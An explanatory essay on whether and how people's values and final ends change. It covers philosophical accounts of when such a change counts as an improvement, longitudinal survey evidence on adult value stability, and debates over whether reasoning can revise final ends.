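# Whether values and goals can change, and when a change is an improvement

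## What does it mean for a value to change, and to change for the better?

Value change is a change in what a person, or any other agent that pursues goals, cares about for its own sake. A student who cares most about mathematics may, at forty, care most about her children. A committed vegetarian may stop seeing anything wrong with eating meat. Philosophers ask whether such changes affect an agent's basic aims, whether reasoning can bring them about, and how to evaluate them. Some changes look like growth and others like corruption, but the person who has changed tends to approve of the result either way.

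Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that real preferences may change gradually or abruptly, under outside pressure or from within, and sometimes with no particular catalyst. Yet for most of the history of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, theorists assumed that an agent's preferences stay fixed and asked only how to act on them, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change* (2023).

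### Ends, preferences and values

A goal, or end, is something an agent tries to bring about. It is an instrumental end if she pursues it only because it serves some further end, and a final end if she pursues it for its own sake. Catching a bus to see a friend is nearly always an instrumental end, while seeing the friend may be a final one. An agent can also pursue something for both reasons. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because she thinks it better at combating corruption. If she stopped believing that it was better at combating corruption, she would have one less reason to prefer democracy but would still prefer it.

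Myopic and shallow goals often seem to need revising. A myopic goal gives the near future more weight than later times merely because it is near. A goal is shallow if an agent holds it without any view of its worth compared with other goals.

A preference is a comparison between options. To prefer hiking to watching a film is to want the hike more, and to be indifferent is to want both equally. Decision theorists often represent a whole set of preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers.

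Valuing something involves more than preferring it or believing it is good. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's four-part account. Someone who values a thing believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, tends to see it as giving her reasons to act, and experiences these responses as warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but does not value it, and people who know her would be mystified if she travelled to Germany to hear some. The fourth component excludes the opposite case, a man who is emotionally gripped by something he thinks is bad and wishes he did not care about. On this account a value can come or go in parts, as when a person stops believing that something is good but keeps responding to it emotionally for years.

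### Telling a change of values from a change of beliefs

Much of what looks like a change of values is only a change in beliefs about means. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that the left ticket is the winner, and then she strongly prefers it. Her basic wants haven't changed, because she wanted to win all along. Her preference for the left ticket is derived, meaning that it rests on another preference together with a belief. A fundamental preference rests on no further preference, and value change in the strict sense is a change in fundamental preferences.

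A change that starts with new information is not always a change of the derived kind. In another of their cases, an outgoing person learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and afterwards she no longer cares for company. The news changed what she wanted, rather than showing her that company was a poor means to something she wanted.

Some economists have doubted that such changes ever occur. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable underlying wants can explain apparent changes of taste. On their model, a heroin addict wants a commodity called "euphoria" throughout, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. A man who gives up the padded shoulders of the 1980s still wants social distinction, but different jackets now confer it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a stable-preference model can exist without being the right one. Heroin acts on the nervous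 system, presumably the physical basis of preferences, so it would be surprising if it left all the fundamental ones intact. Growing up or being pregnant may have similar effects. Hidden constants such as "euphoria" can also be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The fashion explanation is still quite convincing, and it is a useful reminder that people can change their habits without changing what they value.

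Changes in values also differ in how they come about. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Callard counts a change as a person's own work if she changes because she thinks she sees a reason to be in the new condition. A man who stops eating meat because he thinks it unethical meets this condition, unlike one who stops because the shops no longer stock it. Other cases are less clear. When someone starts exercising under peer pressure, for example, it is hard to tell whether the change is a response to reasons. A change of values that is not a response to reasons is usually called value drift.

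Even when someone changes a value for reasons, their deeper values may stay the same. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting family in Hungary because she decided that a good guest enjoys what her hosts have cooked. Her existing commitment to hospitality fully explains this change. She contrasts it with aspiration, her term for working to acquire a value one does not yet fully hold.

Whether a value changed for reasons or by drift does not seem to settle whether the change was an improvement. Raz's criterion concerns what the agent *takes* to be reasons, and a recruit to a cult may have plenty of those. Someone else may grow more patient with age without noticing, let alone deciding to. Callard acknowledges that some value changes are degenerative, and in her essay she assumes that the ones she discusses are for the better.

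### Better by whose measure?

One can judge whether a change of values is an improvement by the values the agent held before it, the values she holds after it, or a standard that depends on neither. But the old and new values often disagree. Bricker observed in *Prudence* (1980) that a person's concept of the good at one time may radically conflict with her concept of it at another.

Suppose a woman in her twenties cares most about research, and twenty years later she cares most about her family. Her younger and older selves each score both ways of living.

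| | Research life | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| Old self | 8 | 3 |
| New self | 2 | 12 |

Exchanging the research life for the family life is a loss of 5 by the old self's scores and a gain of 10 by the new self's. Each self ranks its own preferred life first, so neither set of scores can show on its own that she has improved. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives a case with the same structure. A philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. We need a stable standard to say which life is better for him, but the preferences that were supposed to supply it change with the life he chooses.

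The new self's 12 for family life is higher than the old self's 8 for research, but this doesn't show that the change was a gain overall, because nothing so far justifies comparing numbers from different rows. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares utilities to temperatures, which can be stated equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her values. If we halve the new self's scores, to 1 and 6, she still puts family first and the numbers describe her exactly as well as before, but her top score is now below the old self's 8.

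To compare the rows, one has to put both selves on a common scale. One proposal sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. With only these two lives to score, the result is a tie, since each self gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other. Pettigrew rejects the rule for a different reason. If a man kept imagining worse and worse outcomes, the bottom of his scale would keep dropping, and the rule would imply that he now placed a higher value on a lemon ice cream. Pettigrew still thinks some method of aligning the scales can work. One idea he examines is to use outcomes whose value the change doesn't affect as fixed points. For example, someone whose outlook hardens after she joins the police presumably likes chocolate ice cream and lemon sorbet as much as she did before.

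If the numbers in the table do share a scale, Bykvist would compare them diagonally, setting her attitude to the research life while leading it (8) against her attitude to the family life while leading that one (12). The family life scores higher. This is a reasonable answer to Bykvist's question, which is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Whether her *values* have improved is a different question, because a score measures how well a life fits a set of values, and a life can fit poor values very well. One of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is wondering whether to write a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards so far that the finished book would fall short, and she would wish she had never written it. Her satisfaction would drop even though her taste had apparently improved. Conversely, someone's satisfaction could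 rise because his taste had declined until any paperback delighted him.

Each of the three standards has a weakness. A change can be an improvement when judged by the person's old values, because people sometimes want to want other things. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who prizes seriousness in everything and has no use for frivolity, but would like to care about it a little more. If he loosens up, his old self has grounds to approve. But this standard gives no credit for a good to which the old values assigned no weight, directly or indirectly, and many of the most striking changes involve such goods.

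Judging a change by the new values has roughly the opposite fault, because approval comes too easily. On Scheffler's account, part of valuing something is experiencing one's responses to it as warranted, so anyone who has fully acquired a new value already endorses it, whether she got it from patient reflection or from a skilled manipulator. She may still not approve of the life that comes with it. In Bykvist's example, if a man marries, he will adopt such perfectionist ideas about marriage that he will wish he were single, and if he stays single, he will wish he were married.

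One could say only that the family life is better relative to the woman's new self and worse relative to her old one. That is consistent, but Bykvist calls it a last resort because it doesn't tell us which life is simply better. An independent standard would. It might consist of truths about value that hold whatever anyone wants, or of what the woman would want if she were better informed and had reflected more. It is much harder to show that such a standard exists, and that both selves would have reason to accept it, than to show that it would be useful.

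### Judging the past by present values

The same difficulty affects whole societies, where it can create an illusion of progress. People who look back on the abolition of slavery or the spread of voting rights see earlier views gradually becoming more like their own. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers a sceptic's reply that if progress is measured only by the distance between past and present values, then values that change at random will also appear to progress.

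Past opinions can seem to move steadily towards today's even when opinion changes at random. Suppose a society's opinion on some question moves one unit up or down each year on the toss of a coin. The typical distance (the root mean square) between its opinion today and its opinion *n* years ago is the square root of *n*, which is 10 units for a century ago, 5 units for twenty-five years ago, and zero now. A chart of these distances slopes down towards the present as if history had been heading here, but it would do the same wherever opinion had ended up. Similarly, a woman who reads her old diaries and finds each volume a little wiser than the one before may only be noticing that each is closer to what she thinks now.

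Yudkowsky points out that people do not think their own morality is the best possible. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, and can easily imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns his own for how it treated them. So the idea of a morally wiser being makes sense to us, and "better" cannot just mean "closer to me". He concedes that this does not show that any progress has occurred. Defining progress as the continuation of some trend does not help either. If progress simply meant people helping each other more, a world in which everyone did nothing but help others would be the best possible one by definition, which is at least open to question. A believer in progress still has to identify a direction that does not take the present as its reference point, and explain how people come to hold an ideal they previously lacked.

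The argument removes one piece of evidence for progress, but it does not show that there has been none. A random walk can reach good values, and the end of slavery may be a great improvement for reasons unrelated to its agreement with current opinion. Whether the record looks like a random walk is an empirical question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested counting how often particular moral judgements have reversed, since a true random walk should produce more reversals than a process with a direction.

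### Better, different and incomparable

Even with an independent standard, some changes might be neither for the better nor for the worse. Andersson, in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress*, starts from an idea that the philosopher Ruth Chang made influential, that one thing is only ever better than another in some respect. It makes little sense to ask whether Mozart was better than Michelangelo until someone says at what. For the two selves, the research life may be better with respect to discovery and the family life with respect to intimacy. The selves could agree on both claims and still disagree about whether discovery or intimacy matters more.

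Two states can be incomparable when the respect in which we compare them has several dimensions and no rule for combining them. Freedom may be like this. If a society gains freedom of speech and loses freedom of religion, there may be no answer to whether it has become freer overall. A mixture of gains and losses is not enough to make states incomparable, though. In Andersson's example, a badminton player improves, gets tendonitis, declines and recovers, and at every stage there is a fact about whether she plays better than when she began. Lacking a common unit is not enough either, because an ordering is all we need to say that a later state is better, and units are needed only to say *how much* better.

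Incomparability is also different from equality, and value theorists distinguish them by slightly improving one option. Suppose the research life came with a slightly higher salary. If the two lives had been exactly equal in value, the raise would make the research life better. If it still doesn't seem better, the two lives were not equal to start with. Chang concludes that such things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Others conclude that no comparison holds between them at all.

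Andersson thinks that where no betterness relation holds, there has been no progress, or at least that it is indeterminate whether there has been any. By the same reasoning, there has been no decline. The values are merely different, so calling the change corruption is as mistaken as calling it growth. Narrower questions, such as whether the woman now pays more attention to other people's needs or has less patience with hard problems, often have definite answers. Someone who insists on an overall verdict may have to accept that there is none, and may also be judging both sets of values by the norms of their own time. Andersson notes that using present norms to compare things across time is a bias towards the present, though he allows that this is sometimes the right perspective to take.

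## How much do people's values change in fact?

Most adults' values change slowly. Researchers who question the same people over many years find some lasting change in most of what they measure, but it is usually small. Young adults tend to change the most. People also answer the same question differently from one week to the next, so a change of values can be hard to tell from an inconsistent answer.

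Many of these studies use a list of ten basic values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Security, tradition and conformity ("conservation") lie opposite stimulation and self-direction ("openness to change"). Power and achievement ("self-enhancement") lie opposite benevolence and universalism ("self-transcendence"). Benevolence is care for the people close to one, and universalism is concern for everyone. Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. On this theory, someone who comes to care more about security will usually care less about excitement.

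### Rank order and averages

Suppose three people rate the importance of security at 2, 4 and 6, and ten years later they rate it at 3, 5 and 7. The average has risen by a point, but the person who cared most about security still does. Psychologists would call this perfect rank-order stability. If the later ratings were 6, 4 and 2 instead, the average would be unchanged but the order would be reversed. So individuals can change a lot without moving the average, and everyone can shift in the same direction without lowering the rank-order correlation.

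*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. When people were ranked by how strongly they held a value, the correlation between the first and last rankings averaged 0.44 across nine values, where 1 means that everyone kept their place and 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the last. For each person's ranking of their own values, the average correlation between the start and the end was 0.61.

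The twelve-year correlation of 0.44 probably overstates how much people's values changed, because the correlation between the first two rounds, a year apart, was already only 0.53. People's values presumably don't change that much in a year, so most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1 is probably noise in the answers. If all of it were noise, the twelve-year correlation without noise would be about 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83. That estimate is too high if some people's values did change in the first year, but it is probably closer to the truth than 0.44.

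Average values changed mainly among the youngest group, the Millennials. They came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. At the start they rated stimulation much higher than the oldest generation did, and on the model's estimates about two thirds of that gap closed in twelve years. Millennials also valued hedonism more than any other generation did, but no generation's average for it changed over the period, which suggests that people born later care more about pleasure and don't lose interest in it as they age. These results rest on only 106 Millennials, and on the roughly one quarter of the original panel who completed every round.

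Studies this long are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most earlier studies that followed adults lasted between three months and three years. Two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years, support the Dutch findings. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

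Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies of people before and after events such as war, emigration, education and the birth of a child. They found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, but this figure is hard to interpret. The effects were positive for all four groups of values, between 0.30 and 0.40, although under the theory opposite groups should move in opposite directions. The figures probably record the size of each shift but not its direction, and such a measure would be above zero even if the only changes were noise. The results also varied so widely between studies that Pop and David doubt that a single overall effect makes sense. The largest effect, 0.94 for war and terrorism on conservation values, comes from only three samples. The passage of time alone had effects of 0.28 to 0.46, so it is unclear how much the events added.

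People also choose many of their life events. If police recruits value security more than other people do, they may have learned to during training, or they may have joined because they already did. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) call the first possibility socialisation and the second self-selection in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. Telling the two apart requires measuring people's values before the transition.

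### Lasting change or a return to baseline

Sociologists have studied the same problem with a wider range of questions, mostly about attitudes and habits. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two models of how an adult's answers change over the years. In the active updating model, she adjusts her previous answer in light of new experience, and the adjusted answer becomes her new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, formed earlier in life. Events can push her away from it for a while, but she drifts back.

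Three rounds of interviews are enough to tell the models apart. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it includes whatever changed in between. If they have settled dispositions, the first two answers should predict the third equally well, since each is the same baseline plus a temporary disturbance. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

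E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the last one. The weight φ is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

They applied this to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. One item asks whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change, and most other items showed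 less.

About 40% of the items showed no evidence of updating, and lasting change did not exceed 5% of the sample on any item. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, while leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership, which other people or physical objects help to keep in place, also showed updating. On some items, such as whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared after the age of 30.

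Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons, and a model of updating fitted better in 16%. "Settled" is slightly misleading here, because a person with a settled disposition may give a different answer every time, as long as her answers scatter around the same point.

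Four years is a short time to look for such changes. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels, some of which ran for decades, and found that a model with lasting change fitted best for 297 of 428 measures. The changes were small, though. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, points out that the people in Lersch's data moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Its own analysis of 609 items from five countries similarly found that change during adulthood is common but accounts for little of the difference between adults. In the United States, college graduates changed less than people without a degree.

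If adults rarely change in lasting ways, a society's opinions must change largely because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. American opinion on gay marriage and legalising marijuana shifted considerably in the same years. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, but that the shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement. A society's values can therefore change even when few of its members revise theirs. However, the method would miss a change in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α would absorb it. Noise in the answers also pulls φ towards 0.5, so the method probably misses some real updating.

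### Telling a change from an inconsistent answer

The noise can be substantial even when the questions are serious. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained from a transplant, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

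When people were shown the same pair more than once, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People rarely change their moral outlook several times in two weeks, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of a changed value.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. For 55 people, the answers were relatively inconsistent but the weights held fairly steady, as one would expect of someone who has stable principles and finds some pairs too close to call. Another 49 answered the repeated pairs consistently, but their weights shifted. Of the rest, 147 were steady on both measures and 153 were unsteady on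 both. Because the researchers drew the dividing lines at the median, these numbers don't show how many people changed.

Even a systematic shift has more than one possible explanation. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

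*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* reports that children and adolescents whose values fit together less well at first go on to change them more. Perhaps incoherence prompts them to revise their values. But a similar doubt applies here, because a child who answers carelessly will also look incoherent at first and changeable later.

Persistence is the best single test of whether a measured change in values is real, since a change that is only noise should be gone by a third measurement. But persistence can't show that the person changed in response to reasons, because value drift can last just as long.

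### Attempts to change values

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who receives the treatment. The best-known method is self-confrontation, which the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed at Michigan State University from the 1960s. A participant ranks her values and then learns how her ranking compares with those of people she admires and people she doesn't. In theory, she will be dissatisfied with herself if she resembles the wrong group, and will change her values to remove the discomfort.

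Schwartz and Inbar-Saban had found that people who succeeded in losing weight were more likely to rank "wisdom" above "happiness" than people who failed. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss* (1988), they randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to learn about this difference, join a discussion group or receive no treatment. The first group lost more weight over two months and kept it off for another year. Changes in their value rankings during the two months suggest that the new priorities contributed. But only the weight loss was shown to last, and participants may have ranked wisdom higher because they had just heard that it went with losing weight.

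Ordinary persuasion can work too. In a thesis at Michigan State, Hollen gave participants a message in favour of "a world of beauty", one of the values on Rokeach's list. They ranked it higher straight afterwards, and a month later the effect had grown slightly. Hollen also cites work by Rokeach in which changes lasted for a year or more. Pop and David pooled more recent studies and found that interventions had effects of about 0.5 standard deviations on self-transcendence and self-enhancement values, but these estimates rest on six and three samples respectively. Pop and David call for follow-up measurements to find out how long people take to return to their original priorities.

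### The end of history illusion

People seem to expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the last one. The gap was smaller in older people but still present in those over 50. Similar studies of personality and of preferences, such as favourite foods, gave the same result.

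The gap between reported and predicted change remained when Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". This question tested whether the earlier predictions were merely cautious, since someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may reasonably give her present ratings as her best guess.

A more serious worry is that the design relies on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that people may exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the error could be in their recollections rather than their predictions. The original paper includes one check against measured change, using 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about nine years apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, present personality correlated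 at 0.51 with remembered personality and at 0.65 with predicted personality. So people seemed to remember change accurately but predict too little of it.

This check is weaker than it looks because it concerns personality rather than values, and the two samples took different tests. The 0.52 figure also comes from answers given years apart, which adds noise, while the 0.65 figure comes from two sets of answers given in one sitting. In the Dutch panel, correlations between value ratings fell to about 0.5 within a year, so part of the apparent error in prediction may be noise in the measurement of actual change.

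A better design is to follow the people who made the predictions, as Busseri and Harris (2020) did in *Life Satisfaction and the 'End of History Illusion'* with 2,390 American adults who had predicted how satisfied with life they would be in ten years. On an eleven-point scale, people expected their satisfaction to change by an average of 0.82 points, up or down, and it changed by 0.97, which fits the illusion. But only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. People in their thirties to fifties tended to expect more improvement than they got. Satisfaction is not a value, however, and neither study asked people to predict their values and then measured them a decade later. Since the panels show little lasting change in older adults, a 60-year-old who expects to keep her values may well be right.

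### Changed values and changed beliefs

*The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) defines value change as a change in the importance of a value, as shown by a person's ratings or rankings on a questionnaire. This definition is sensible for research, but it doesn't distinguish final ends from instrumental ones. The Dutch panel measured the value of power with a single item, "social recognition", which Millennials rated lower as they grew older. They may have stopped caring about recognition for its own sake, or they may have always wanted it for the jobs and friends it could bring, and needed it less once they had them.

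The effect of war is ambiguous in the same way. Pop and David suggest that people who have lived without security learn how much a good life depends on it. If so, they rate security higher because they have acquired a true belief, and what they want for its own sake may not have changed. Someone can also change her answer to the survey question on abortion after learning a new fact, without any change in her final values.

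A questionnaire could ask whether someone would still want recognition if it brought her no friends, money or influence. That would come closer to measuring what she values for its own sake, but she may not know the answer, since she may never have had recognition without those benefits.

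## Can reasoning revise a final end, or only the means to it?

If a woman wants social recognition for its own sake, it isn't obvious what reason she could have to stop wanting it. Instrumentalists hold that reasoning can improve her choice of means but has no authority over her final ends, except when one interferes with the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* discusses the work of Candace Vogler, a philosopher who notices that instrumentalism is the default view in contemporary philosophy even though its critics have refuted it many times. She infers that instrumentalism must rest on a compelling insight.

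### Where the chain of reasons stops

*Choosing Ends*, by Schmidtz, describes Kate, who becomes a surgeon because she expects it to bring her prestige. Suppose, going a little beyond his example, that prestige is a shallow final end that she has never weighed against anything else.

Kate is studying anatomy so that she can qualify as a surgeon, and she wants to be a surgeon because people admire surgeons. Each reason justifies one end by naming a further end that it serves. The chain has to stop somewhere, and it stops at prestige, which Kate wants for its own sake. If an end can be justified only by showing that it serves a further one, then nothing can justify Kate's pursuit of prestige, and nothing can show that it is a mistake unless it interferes with her other ends.

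Means-end reasoning stops at a final end, but some other kind of reasoning might still apply there. Bertrand Russell ruled this out by definition. In a 1954 passage that Schmidtz quotes, he wrote that reason concerns only the selection of means and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". A critic can reject this definition and use "reason" more broadly.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reconstructs it, David Hume's argument in the *Treatise* (1739–40) is that reason discovers truth and falsehood, so it can assess only things that are true or false. Beliefs qualify because they represent the world as being a certain way. Desires don't represent anything, so a person who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error of reason. We can fault a desire only when it rests on a false belief, and even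 then the fault is in the belief. On Hume's view, according to Finlay's *Against All Reason* (2023), practical reasoning is just theoretical reasoning in the service of desire.

The argument may apply to means as well as ends. Intentions aren't true or false either, so Hume can't fault someone who knows what she must do to get what she wants and doesn't do it. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the window, but sits on the windowsill singing. He has no false beliefs, yet he seems irrational. Many philosophers conclude that Hume was not an instrumentalist, and that he doubted that practical reason exists. An instrumentalist has to explain why reason governs means but not ends.

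James Dreier's explanation (2001) adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Adding the rule of inference as an extra premise doesn't help, because he won't apply that either. Dreier's parallel case is someone who has ends and knows the means to them, but is never moved to take those means. Giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational wouldn't help, because she wouldn't take the means to that end either. So the disposition to take the means to one's ends can't just be another end, and without it, Dreier argues, a person couldn't respond to any practical reasons. He concludes that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't follow, because although people may need the disposition in order to have reasons, that doesn't settle what the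 reasons are.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, concentrates on ends. An instrumentalist has to explain why wanting something gives a person any reason to pursue it. If a desire were only a tendency to act, it wouldn't. If a friend asks a man whether he was wise to buy an early Rembrandt, "I had set my heart on it" is a reasonable answer, but "I had a tendency to" is bizarre. Fehige therefore counts something as a person's end if thinking of it fully and vividly, while calm and awake, would please her. This is probably the better defence, because it explains why ends matter without assuming that anything has value apart from what people care about. It also allows people to be wrong about their own ends. Kate may believe that she wants prestige even though an accurate picture of it would not please her.

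The view that reasons come only from desires still has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, it implies that a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows which button would start one, ought to press it.

### Williams and the sound deliberative route

Bernard Williams also thought that reasons depend on what a person already cares about, but he allowed deliberation to do much more than find means. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he calls all of an agent's motives together her "subjective motivational set", or S. It contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. He later wrote that someone has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from her S.

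A sound route of deliberation has to correct false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He wrongly thinks he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle. Deliberation can also include working out when to pursue each of several aims so that they fit together, or deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. Williams credits Aurel Kolnai with the point that merely discovering a causal means to an end is not yet practical reasoning.

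The route can also include imagination, which matters more for final ends. A person may want something only because he has never pictured what it would be like, and lose the desire once he does. Imagination can also create new desires. If Kate spends an evening with a famous surgeon who keeps checking his phone for mentions of his name, she may find that she no longer wants to be famous, even though she hasn't discovered that fame is a bad means to something else.

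Williams does set a limit, because he thinks deliberation has to start from a person's existing motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his existing motives would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family would still say that there is a reason for him to enlist. Williams calls this a claim about an external reason, and finds it very plausible that all such claims are false. A reason must be something a person could act on, and Owen could act on this one only if he came to believe in it and so acquired a new motive. If his family are right, he should be able to acquire that motive by deliberating correctly. But none of his existing motives could lead him to it, and if one could, the reason would have been internal all along.

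On Williams's view, deliberation can remove members of S as well as add them, so enough deliberation could leave Kate with few of the motives she started with. But he denies that any reason would apply to her whatever she cared about at the start. A woman who cared only about prestige, and still wanted it after imagining it accurately, would have no reason to give it up. We can rarely be sure that we have met such a person, though. When a man says he has no interest in his health, we may still tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

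### Making a vague end definite

Many ends are too vague to act on. If Kate wants prestige, she still has to decide among whom and for what. Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson all argue that people can deliberate about ends as well as means, and answering such questions is one way to do it. Wiggins, interpreting Aristotle, distinguishes what brings an end about, as a drug relieves pain, from what counts as achieving all or part of it. Someone who asks what would count as a good life is still working out what her end is. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends and distinguishes it from means-end reasoning and from deducing what to do from a rule.

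Kate could make her end definite in many ways, so she needs a basis for choosing between them. In his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson proposed that a person should specify an end so that it best fits all her other ends. This resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust judgements and principles to each other until they fit. Suppose Kate also cares about honesty and about being good at her work. Public fame fits these badly, because a mediocre surgeon can get it with a good publicist. The respect of colleagues who can judge her operations fits them better. If she settles on that, her end has changed as well as become clearer. A prize for a paper with invented data would have satisfied the old end as long as nobody found out, but it would not satisfy the new one.

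An instrumentalist can reply that Kate's final ends have not changed. Perhaps the respect of colleagues is just the form of prestige she has picked. Schmidtz makes a similar point against commentators on Aristotle. A person can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise, and can choose a maroon tie without reconsidering the suit. Or perhaps Kate has made an ordinary trade-off between ends, giving up some prestige for honesty and competence, which she also wanted for their own sake.

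One test is whether the undeserved prize still attracts her. If it does, and she turns it down because accepting it would be dishonest, honesty has outweighed her old end without changing it. If the prize no longer attracts her at all, she no longer has the old end. Specification can produce either result.

Richardson himself raises a further doubt, that deliberation might change ends without doing so rationally. His answer relies on how well a person's ends fit together, and an instrumentalist may reply that this matters only to someone who wants them to fit. Dreier's argument makes that reply harder to defend. If taking the means to one's ends is a requirement of reason and not a further end, making one's ends fit together might be a requirement too. The two cases differ somewhat, because a person whose ends fit together badly can still respond to reasons, while on Dreier's account a person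 who never takes any means can't.

Specification alone narrows an end but doesn't abolish it. Kate can refine her idea of prestige until it means little more than doing work that good surgeons would respect, but she starts by accepting prestige as an end and asking what it means. Richardson takes seriously the suspicion that most people never deliberate about their ultimate ends at all, and that philosophers invented such ends. He tries to answer it with realistic examples.

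### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

Schmidtz argues that the instrumentalist's own means-end reasoning can reach final ends. In another version of Kate's story, she is a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which. She chooses surgery because it will give her a career, and she comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the word for midwifery, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

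Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. This is his reply to the objection that if she chose surgery in order to have a career, then surgery is only a means to having one. Schmidtz may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job. It doesn't follow that he now writes only for the job, and he may well still want to write after he retires.

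The two versions of Kate differ in what happens when her original goal disappears. If she is a surgeon only for the prestige and stops wanting prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon. The teenager's goal of settling on a career also disappears, but only because she has achieved it, and she still has her reasons for practising surgery. Schmidtz concedes that she may keep a broader goal, finding things to live for, but he denies that this makes everything she loves a means to it. If Kate chose a husband in order to have someone to love, and he dies in an accident, she can't just return to the original goal and pick someone else, because by then she was devoted to him in particular.

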